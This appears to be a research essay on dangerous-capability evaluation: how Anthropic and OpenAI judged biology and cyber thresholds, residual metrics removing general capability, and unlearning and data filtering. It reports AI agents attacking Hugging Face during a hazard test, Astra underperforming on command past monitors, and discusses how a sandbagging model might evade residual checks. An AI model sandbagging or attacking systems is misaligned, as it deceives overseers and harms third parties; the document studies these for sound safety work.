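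Most of these decisions rest on comparisons between models. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, Anthropic treats a new model as having passed a threshold if earlier models count as having passed it, and as not having passed if a model at least as strong has not. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 similarly on the automation of AI research, finding it less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test.

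These comparisons rely on the correlation that critics complain about. If danger did not generally rise with capability, finding a stronger model below a threshold would be no reason to clear a weaker one. Comparisons save a great deal of testing, but Anthropic still has to judge at least one model on direct evidence, and the judgments about all the others depend on that one.

The Mythos series plays this role. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Anthropic releases each version's underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer restrictions. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

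The next judgment was on Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that the conclusion depends mainly on the opinions of a few experts. There were possibly fewer than ten, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The experts found that the model lacked strategic judgment, could not generate ideas at an expert's level, and gave poorly calibrated technical advice. Anthropic had published no evidence that an outside organisation had checked its biological and chemical assessment before release.

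The review also questions one of the automated tests, which involves designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The review estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. At the wages it quotes, $150 to $250 an hour, the ratio would be six to fifteen, not counting the model's use of a GPU. Higher limits might have raised the model's score, and underestimating a model is the more serious error in a test meant to rule out danger.

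Later judgments built on that one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the biological and chemical tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

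In these cases, the deciding evidence went beyond general capability. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many ordinary evaluations while several of the disqualifying weaknesses remained, so a general score alone would not have shown what Anthropic cared about. But the evidence came largely from experts working with the models rather than from quick tests with a cut-off.

If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every comparison can also look reassuring even though the later models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic already puts strong biological filters on models it believes are below CB-2, which reduces the harm from a wrong answer because the public version would still have protection.

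### Cybersecurity and Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a developer concluding that a model had crossed a high threshold. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks at all levels of severity. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

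On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

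OpenAI slowed down because of the July attack on Hugging Face as well as the test results. Its agents had carried out the attack while taking a hazard test called ExploitGym. In response to the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards. Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, was not involved in the attack, so the harm came from a model below that threshold.

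#### What the benchmarks added

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The FrontierCyber results below come from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, and the last row is a general capability score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
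| ExploitBench, recent flaws only | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

A developer watching only the general index would have seen almost no change between a High model and a Critical one. The index also ranks models differently from ExploitGym. OpenAI gives both scores for five models, two of its own and three of Anthropic's, and their rank correlation is −0.2. Claude Opus 5 scores 63.1 on the index, ahead of Astra, but solved only 22% of ExploitGym. Five models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the companies' test conditions may have differed. Still, general capability did not predict hazard scores well for these models, as the critics' argument requires it to.

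However, this index may have been a poor measure of how Astra had improved. Its scores on some other general tests rose a great deal, including from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. A general score that gave more weight to long tasks might have predicted the jump in hacking ability.

According to thezvi, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Fable 5 scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet Opus 5 was worse at combining many exploits than Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5. This was partly because Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, though thezvi suspects that the model's smaller size also mattered. Anthropic gave Opus 5 filters that interrupt users 85% less often than Fable 5's. Without cyber tests, Anthropic would have had little basis for treating two models with similar general capability so differently.

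#### What settled the question

None of the benchmark scores could show that Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns undiscovered flaws in complete, well-defended systems. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for progress towards exploiting them. Astra also receives the fix for each one.

Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark cannot measure how far Astra's ability exceeds it. Some of the flaws that Astra was asked to exploit had probably also appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

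OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Sol's score dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%, and Astra's from 100% to 39%. Some of the drop may come from stricter scoring, because the original test gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success. But Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on the new test, a much larger difference than on the original. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which no benchmark score would have recorded.

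The most direct evidence came from open-ended work on real software in OpenAI's laboratory. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts discovered that the test copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

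OpenAI says it relied on both the benchmarks and the expert assessments, but does not say how much weight it gave each. The wording of the threshold makes the expert assessments far more important. The benchmarks showed early that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol, which was a good reason to investigate and to pause some of the work. During the investigation, Astra did something very close to what the threshold describes.

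Even this evidence leaves room for doubt. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI reported two successes of its own. Irregular found that Astra could use previously unknown flaws to attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in its main test. Someone who wanted to keep Astra at High could have used these results to argue for it, but OpenAI rated it Critical.

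The contrast with biology exists mostly because developers can safely test real cyberattacks but not biological weapons. A developer can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine, report the flaws and see a result within two days. But cyber tests also quickly stop being useful. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had retired the tests it used for that level because models had saturated them.

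### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

In biology, hazard tests have led developers to take precautions but have rarely settled whether a model passed a threshold. The answer then depends on how a developer interprets its own policy, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result. Critics worry that developers can reinterpret or rewrite a threshold once a model gets close to it.

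Their best example is the CB-2 threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's review of the system card for a model released in May 2026. It now covers models that can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, meaning that of world-leading specialists. thezvi calls the new threshold strictly harder to meet and objects to its assumption that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. The system card called the change a clarification, but the policy called it a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists CB-2 as an updated threshold, along with the one for automating AI research.

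The difference in wording may have affected Anthropic's judgment soon afterwards that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. Anthropic also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old threshold as thezvi quotes it. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, since the uplift might not extend to novel weapons, but the new wording made it easier to conclude that the model was below CB-2.

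Anthropic had also promised in its first policy, in 2023, that by the time a model reached the safety level later applied to Opus 4, it would have defined the level above it. In its February 2026 review, the company acknowledged that the higher levels were still largely undefined.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat programs, before it knew which steps in making a weapon would remain difficult for them. Keeping a badly worded threshold would also attach expensive safeguards to the wrong models. The critics' case is strongest when a revision makes a threshold harder to reach, comes just as models approach it, and is given a milder name, all of which are true of the change to CB-2.

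A developer can also loosen a framework by changing its tests. OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical-level biology tests in the same system card that cleared Astra, and it expects to adjust the new cut-offs as it learns more. It has partly answered the suspicion that it changed the tests to clear Astra. It says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published Astra's results on the old tests, which were also far below the cut-offs. The old tests had faults too, including one on which some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the software that each question had a single right answer.

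In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the safety level Anthropic chose for that model but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Reviewing Opus 5 later, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was relying on impressions instead.

Developers do not always choose the lenient reading. OpenAI chose the stricter one for Astra, though the consequences were moderate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, restricted its most powerful cyber tools, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI still released the model. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model that passed the next threshold might have needed protections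 that the company doubted it could build alone. That would have given Anthropic a much stronger reason to conclude that the model had not passed.

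## Metrics that remove general capability from the hazard score

Claude Opus 5 was worse at hacking than expected from its general capability. A critic who thinks hazard tests mostly re-measure general capability might suggest scoring only this difference.

Statisticians call the departure a residual. To calculate it, a researcher collects a hazard score h and a general capability score g for each of a set of baseline models, then fits the line that best predicts h from g:

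ĥᵢ = a + b gᵢ.

The usual method, least squares, chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The residual of model i is its actual score minus its predicted one:

eᵢ = hᵢ − ĥᵢ.

A positive residual means a model does better on the hazard test than models of its general capability usually do. By construction, the residuals average zero across the baseline models and have no linear correlation with g, so the metric fully addresses the critics' complaint.

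### Three invented models

Suppose a developer measures both scores in standard deviations from the baseline average. The line then passes through zero, and its slope equals the correlation between the two scores. Suppose also that the slope is 0.875, the figure Ren and colleagues found for WMDP biology, and that the developer requires stronger safeguards when h reaches 1.5.

| Model | General capability (g) | Predicted hazard score | Actual hazard score (h) | Residual | Reaches 1.5? |
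|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.9 | +0.15 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.80 | No |
| C | 2.5 | 2.19 | 0.9 | −1.29 | No |

Model B ranks first by residual, although it scores lowest on hazardous knowledge. Model A scores far higher and is the only one that needs the safeguards, but its residual is close to zero because its score is about what you would expect from such a capable model.

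A model exactly on the trend has a residual of zero, however dangerous it is. With g = 4, it would score 3.5 on the hazard test, two standard deviations above the cut-off, but have the same residual as an average model. Developers could scale up their models for years without raising their residuals.

A low cut-off for the residual does not solve the problem. The cut-off would have to be 0.15 or lower to catch A. Residuals in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.48, so if they follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 0.15 would flag about 38% of all models, including about 38% of the weakest.

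A person who wants help with a virus gets the same help whether the model learned virology from special training or from its size and broad training data, so the danger depends on h. The residual has a correlation of only 0.48 with h, so it cannot replace an absolute cut-off. Developers can still report the residual beside the hazard score to show how much of the score general capability accounts for, which is 1.75 of A's 1.9 and none of B's 0.8.

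### Specialised training and removed knowledge

Model B's residual is 1.65 times the usual scatter, and only about one model in 20 would have a residual that high by chance. If B's developer did not intend to teach it virology, the residual is a reason to examine its training data.

It also matters for the next model. Suppose B's training data would add the same 0.8 to the hazard score of a larger model. An ordinary model reaches the cut-off at a general capability of 1.71, but one trained like B would reach it at 0.8. The developer would learn this while B was still well below the cut-off, early enough to change the data or start building safeguards.

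Residuals can also help show that a developer has removed hazardous knowledge. A low hazard score alone is weak evidence of this, because a crude removal technique might have damaged the whole model. If C's general capability had fallen to 1.03, its hazard score of 0.9 would be exactly on trend. Since C's general capability is still 2.5, whatever lowered its hazard score left most of its other abilities intact. It is more convincing to compare two versions of one model, with and without the removal, as most experiments on removing knowledge do.

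### Suspiciously low scores

Model C's hazard score of 0.9 could also worry its developer. Before the test, the developer would have predicted a score of 2.19 and, given the usual scatter, about a 92% chance of reaching the cut-off. The case for leaving off the stronger safeguards depends entirely on this one surprising result being right.

The developer may have removed the knowledge or tested the model badly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and how much computing the model can use while answering.

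Or the model may have underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. If residuals on the test had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as in the earlier illustration, that drop would exceed three standard deviations. Checking the residual might therefore have revealed behaviour that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

But the same drop could occur because knowledge was removed, for example by filtering the training data, because the model was poorly tested, or because it deliberately underperformed. The residual alone cannot identify the cause. A residual as low as C's should also occur by chance in about one result in 250, so an organisation that checked 100 models on five hazard tests would expect to see about two.

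The developer needs other evidence to find the cause of a low score. If it filtered the training data, it should have a record of what it removed. It can also test the model again with better prompts, better tools and more time. A large rise would point to poor testing the first time. If the score stays low, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may be deliberately underperforming. Until the developer can name and check a cause, it has good reason not to count the low score as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic had such a cause for Opus 5's relatively weak hacking, since it had deliberately avoided training the model on cyber tasks.

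A model that deliberately underperformed only as much as it needed to would probably escape notice. A model with A's general capability needs to score only slightly below 1.5 to avoid the safeguards. If it scored 1.4, its residual would be −0.35, and nearly a quarter of models that weren't underperforming on purpose would have a residual at least that low. The check works best against models far above the cut-off, because they have to lower their scores the most to get below it.

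### Choices that change the residual

#### Benchmarks in the general score

Ren and colleagues' general capability score includes medical exam questions, which overlap with hazardous biology. Subtracting a general score that contains much biology removes part of what the researcher wants to find. Suppose biology benchmarks make up a quarter of the general score's weight, and B's special training raises its scores on them by 0.8 as well. B's general score then rises by about 0.2, and its residual falls from 0.80 to about 0.63.

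Leaving all biology out of the general score also causes a problem, because a model trained to be a good medical assistant would then have a high residual on WMDP even if it had learned nothing especially hazardous. A general score without biology is suited to detecting unusual knowledge of biology. To find out whether a model has learned more hazardous biology than its ordinary biology would suggest, a researcher should instead compare its WMDP score with a score made only from harmless biology questions.

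Even arbitrary decisions about how to divide benchmarks can affect the combined score. Ho and colleagues combine benchmarks using each one's average score, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves has almost the same effect as doubling its weight.

Developers could also lower a model's residual by inflating its general score, g. Epoch AI notes that developers can optimise their models for popular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Inflating g by 0.5 would lower the residual by 0.44 without removing any hazardous knowledge. Conversely, a narrow model that is very capable in its own field may have a high residual mainly because its weakness in other fields lowers its general score.

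#### Baseline models

A model's residual depends on which other models the researcher compares it with. If every developer began training on B's virology data, the whole line would rise by 0.8 and B's residual would fall to zero, although B had not changed. If most developers filtered out virology, an ordinary unfiltered model would begin to look specialised. A framework that used residuals would have to keep its baseline constant, or at least report results against both an old baseline and a new one.

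The researcher should also leave the model under test out of the baseline, because an extreme model pulls the line towards itself. Without that model, the line is less certain at the frontier, where each new model is likely to be more capable than nearly all the baseline models. With 26 baseline models, the standard error of the line would be about 0.1 at B's level of general capability and 0.22 at A's. Model A's residual of +0.15 is smaller than the standard error at its level, so it wouldn't show whether A is above or below the trend.

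#### Straight or S-shaped

Test scores cannot go above 100%, and on a four-option test such as WMDP they rarely fall far below 25%. A straight line ignores both limits. An S-shaped curve that respects them is

ĥ = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(g − β))),

where c is the score from guessing, β sets the difficulty of the test and α sets how steeply scores rise. Kearns fits a curve of this form to benchmark scores, using model size in place of g.

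With c = 0.25, α = 1 and β = 0, the curve predicts a score of 45% for a model one standard deviation below average and 80% for a model one standard deviation above. A straight line through those two points predicts 114% at g = 3, where the curve predicts 96%. A model exactly on the curve at g = 3 would therefore score 18 points below the line, and its developer might wrongly conclude that it was underperforming on purpose.

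Researchers can instead convert scores to log-odds, which straightens the curve, and then fit a line. But log-odds magnify small differences between high scores. A rise from 96% to 98% counts more than six times as much as a rise from 70% to 72%. No formula can recover differences that a saturated test did not measure, so a harder test is better. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, estimates hazardous knowledge in log-odds units from a bank of questions, which would suit this comparison better than a raw percentage.

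The maximum score is also sometimes uncertain. ExploitGym tests models on attacking 898 real software flaws, but estimates that only 60–70% of them allow the required attack. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score. A model that solves 40% of the tasks is then about 62% of the way to the maximum, which changes its position on an S-shaped curve.

#### Measurement error

Subtracting the score predicted from general capability removes most of the real differences between models but none of the noise in the hazard score. On a 400-question test, a model that scores 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise makes up about 5% of their variance before the subtraction and about 23% of the variance in the residuals.

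Noise in the general score, g, makes the fitted line too flat. The fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of g, the share of its variance that is not noise. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) estimated that a general score from six benchmarks on a public leaderboard had a reliability of 0.579 with raw scores and 0.789 after correcting four of the benchmarks for lucky guesses.

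Suppose the true slope is 0.875 and a model with a general capability of 2 is on trend, so its residual should be zero. With a reliability of 0.789, the fitted slope would be about 0.69 and the model's residual would be +0.37. With a reliability of 0.579, the residual would be +0.74, nearly as high as B's. The residuals would still contain a good deal of general capability, so the most capable models would all appear to have had special training in the hazardous subject, and weak models would appear to have had their knowledge removed.

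### Residuals in ordinary benchmarks

Using residuals in safety frameworks is best treated as a proposal, because most of the relevant evidence comes from benchmarks of ordinary knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have studied whether systematic differences between models' scores on these benchmarks remain after accounting for general capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted one capability number per model and an S-shaped curve per benchmark to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The curves explained 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

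Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text and images. The profile resembles the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found using principal component analysis. A residual on a hazard test could reveal a developer's priorities in the same way. However, testing conditions might also explain the pattern Ho and colleagues found, because many of the scores came from outside sources that did not use the same scaffold for every model.

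#### Separating a subject from a single test

The residual from a single test combines the model's ability in the subject, beyond what its general capability predicts, with the quirks of that test. Researchers can separate the two by using several tests of the same subject. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis, the standard statistical method for this, to divide benchmark scores into abilities that many tasks share and variation specific to one task.

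*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a version that comes close to what a hazard residual is meant to do, called the bifactor model. Adapted to several tests of one hazardous subject, it would be

hᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + μⱼsᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where hᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, sᵢ is its special ability in the subject, and λⱼ and μⱼ are how strongly the test depends on each ability. What remains in eᵢⱼ is peculiar to that model on that test. Suppose that a developer has four virology tests, and that half the variance of each test's residual comes from s. If the rest is independent from test to test, s accounts for 80% of the variance in the average of the four residuals.

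The bifactor model requires g and s to be uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* considers unlikely for real capabilities. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each model a separate ability in every domain and assumes that the model's answers in a domain depend only on that ability. This approach suits an absolute cut-off better, because a model's ability in virology would include any contribution from general capability.

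#### How much is left

In many data sets, little remains once researchers remove the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. It found no support for a second factor. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. After removing the general factor, it found that questions from the same subject were hardly more correlated than questions from different subjects.

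That study had only 29 models, however, so it could show only that separate subject abilities with a correlation of 0.8 or less were unlikely. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used answers from 1,000 open-weight models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects. Even so, treating them as two abilities predicted unseen answers better than treating them as one. Among models that are equal in one ability, a correlation of 0.965 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.26 in the other. A study of a few dozen models could easily miss differences of this size.

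Federiakin found larger residual correlations between individual benchmarks. After he removed a general factor from the scores of 3,792 models, the residuals of MMLU and GSM8K correlated at +0.40, probably because both benchmarks include mathematics. The residuals of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56. He suggests that the loose common sense HellaSwag rewards may conflict with the factual accuracy TruthfulQA tests.

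The results from a second data set, with 1,543 models and six harder benchmarks, were less reassuring. With raw scores, Federiakin's best-fitting model linked the residuals of five pairs of benchmarks. After he corrected for guessing, it linked four pairs, only two of which were among the original five. The link between GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both test advanced knowledge, appeared only after the correction. Anyone calculating residuals for a multiple-choice test such as WMDP should check whether correcting for guessing changes the result.

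How well a metric removes general capability depends on what the researcher subtracts, and model size is a poor substitute for a general capability score. In Kearns's data on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Removing the effect of model size reduced it only to 0.48, so the residuals remained correlated across unrelated tasks.

In Kearns's linear model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he used an S-shaped curve and included model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He takes this as a sign that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size. But the shares were nearly the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the S-shaped curve without any information about size, so the curve seems to have made most of the difference.

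### A cyber score beside a general score

The closest existing measure for a hazardous field is the gap between a model's Cyber ECI and its general ECI, both capability indices from Epoch AI. The indices use comparable scales, so the gap works much like a residual, although Epoch AI does not present it as one.

The cyber gap avoids some of the problems above. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so calculating the gap subtracts little of a model's hacking ability from itself, whereas Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices reuse benchmarks from the general index. Epoch AI also gives 90% intervals for its domain scores, which help show whether a gap is larger than the noise. A model gets a domain score only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks, which excludes models with only very high or very low scores.

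But calculating a gap requires both a hazard score and a general capability score, and the models of greatest concern may have only one. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. Epoch AI needs results on at least four benchmarks to calculate a general score, and a developer may not run or publish that many for a model it has not released widely.

Epoch AI scales the two indices to rise at the same pace, so the typical gap would stay near zero even if hacking ability began to outpace general capability in every model at once. Only an absolute measure, such as the number of well-defended systems a model can break into, would show the change.

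## Metrics that respond to safeguards

A residual compares a model with other models. A developer can check whether a safeguard works by testing the same model with and without it. Both versions have the same size and nearly the same training, so any difference in results comes from the safeguard or from noise. A mitigation-sensitive measure is one that changes when someone adds, removes or defeats a safeguard.

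The developer should report two changes, one in the hazard score h and one in the general capability score g:

Δh = h(with) − h(without)
Δg = g(with) − g(without).

If c is the score from guessing, it also helps to report how much of the model's above-chance knowledge has gone:

share removed = (h(without) − h(with)) / (h(without) − c).

Reporting only the hazard score can be badly misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge but had actually collapsed, with a general accuracy of 26.3%, about what guessing would give. Further training on the hazardous subject partly repaired the model, raising its general accuracy to 54.5%. Other unlearning methods hardly changed the model.

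Which measure registers a safeguard depends on whether it changes what the model knows or only what users can get out of it.

| Safeguard | Score on a hazard test | Resistance to harmful requests | Effect once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Falls | May rise | Lasts longest |
| Unlearning | Falls | May rise | Usually easy to reverse |
| Refusal training | Hardly changes, if the model answers the questions | Rises | Easy to remove |
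| Filters on inputs and outputs | Unchanged, if testers bypass the filters | Rises | None |

GPT-6 Astra's refusals on OpenAI's biology tests showed that the two conditions in the second column matter. A developer who wants to measure knowledge should test a version of the model that does not refuse.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024, and they wanted unlearning to lower a model's accuracy on it without lowering scores on MMLU or on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Their unlearning method, CUT, disrupted the model's internal activity on hazardous text and kept it close to the original on harmless text. WMDP scores fell significantly, while general scores mostly stayed the same. Unlearning was attractive because a jailbroken model would still lack the hazardous knowledge, and Li and colleagues reported that the adversarial attacks they tried did not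 restore it.

Later tests of RMU, a method from the same WMDP project, were much less encouraging. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one in which a very small amount of further training on unrelated material restored most of the hazardous capability. In another, accuracy on WMDP biology returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The testers concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge without removing it.

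A low WMDP score straight after unlearning shows that the model no longer displays the knowledge, but not that the knowledge is gone. Researchers also need to test the model again after trying to train the knowledge back in, which can change how the unlearning methods rank. In the TRIAGE experiments, models treated with the methods that looked best before further training regained the most knowledge after it.

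Other recent papers also found that models can regain unlearned knowledge. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), training on the forgotten subject weakened unlearning more than training on other subjects did. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, and none prevented a model from relearning WMDP's biology. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) made some progress by adding a training stage after unlearning, which reduced how much WMDP knowledge a three-billion-parameter model regained. But unlearning can also reduce general ability, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports a clear trade-off between lowering WMDP scores and preserving MMLU scores.

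#### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep the hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The fairest test of this is to train two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a small language model scored every training document for harmful content about weapons, and the researchers dropped the documents above a cut-off. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge, code, prose and ordinary science showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, so the 2.9-point fall removed a third of its above-chance accuracy. If the reported margins of ±0.4 are standard errors, the true share is probably between 22%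 and 44%.

A model that starts so close to chance is weak evidence about models that score above 80%. The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. When the researchers added the classifier that had done best on their own labelled documents to the filter, the results got worse and the hazard score rose slightly. They suspect that these documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real training data closely enough. They left open whether the effect would survive further training.

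O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep some harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

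O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix a problem with the hazard test. Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46%, so a model can do far better than chance (25%) without knowing any biology. If a model's score falls from 70% to 46%, it appears to have lost 53% of its above-chance knowledge, but it may have lost all of it if what remains is a preference for long answers. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version. These models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

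The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards they had added to finished models for comparison. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on, and someone with more money could train for longer.

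Two other studies measured how much further training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. Both used harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method reserves part of the network for biology during training, then deletes that part. Some biology articles will always be missed in labelling, and the method is meant to store what the model learns from them in the reserved part too. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up in the subject, compared with 85–92 million after ordinary filtering and 13 million after RMU. The method slowed training on other subjects by about 6%.

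Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. With the phrases hidden, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, reached a level in medicine that an unfiltered model could reach with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. With documents dropped, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only slightly in biology.

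The studies agree that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but not on how much longer. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after the medical phrases were replaced with a blank marker. Shilov and colleagues found ordinary filtering about seven times as durable as unlearning. All the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and larger models tend to learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

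Filtering has another weakness that an ordinary hazard test does not detect. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model that can search the web may find such a passage, so a developer that filters its data should also run the hazard test with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone with the same search tool could look up the passage without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Some safeguards applied after training stopped models from using the passage, but none of the combinations they tried held up when a model was both trained further and given such passages.

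Companies have published little about their own filtering. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big companies could easily do such work but are secretive about it, partly for competitive reasons and partly over copyright. A public comparison would also be expensive, because a developer would have to train its largest model twice, with and without filtering. It could train a smaller pair and report the difference, as Chen and colleagues did, but someone would have to check that the result holds at full size.

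### What users can obtain

Most safeguards on commercial models leave hazardous knowledge in place and are meant to stop users from reaching it. *FUSE* measures this knowledge and users' access to it separately, in chemistry and biology, for the same 12 commercial models. The models come from four families and were released between March 2023 and August 2026.

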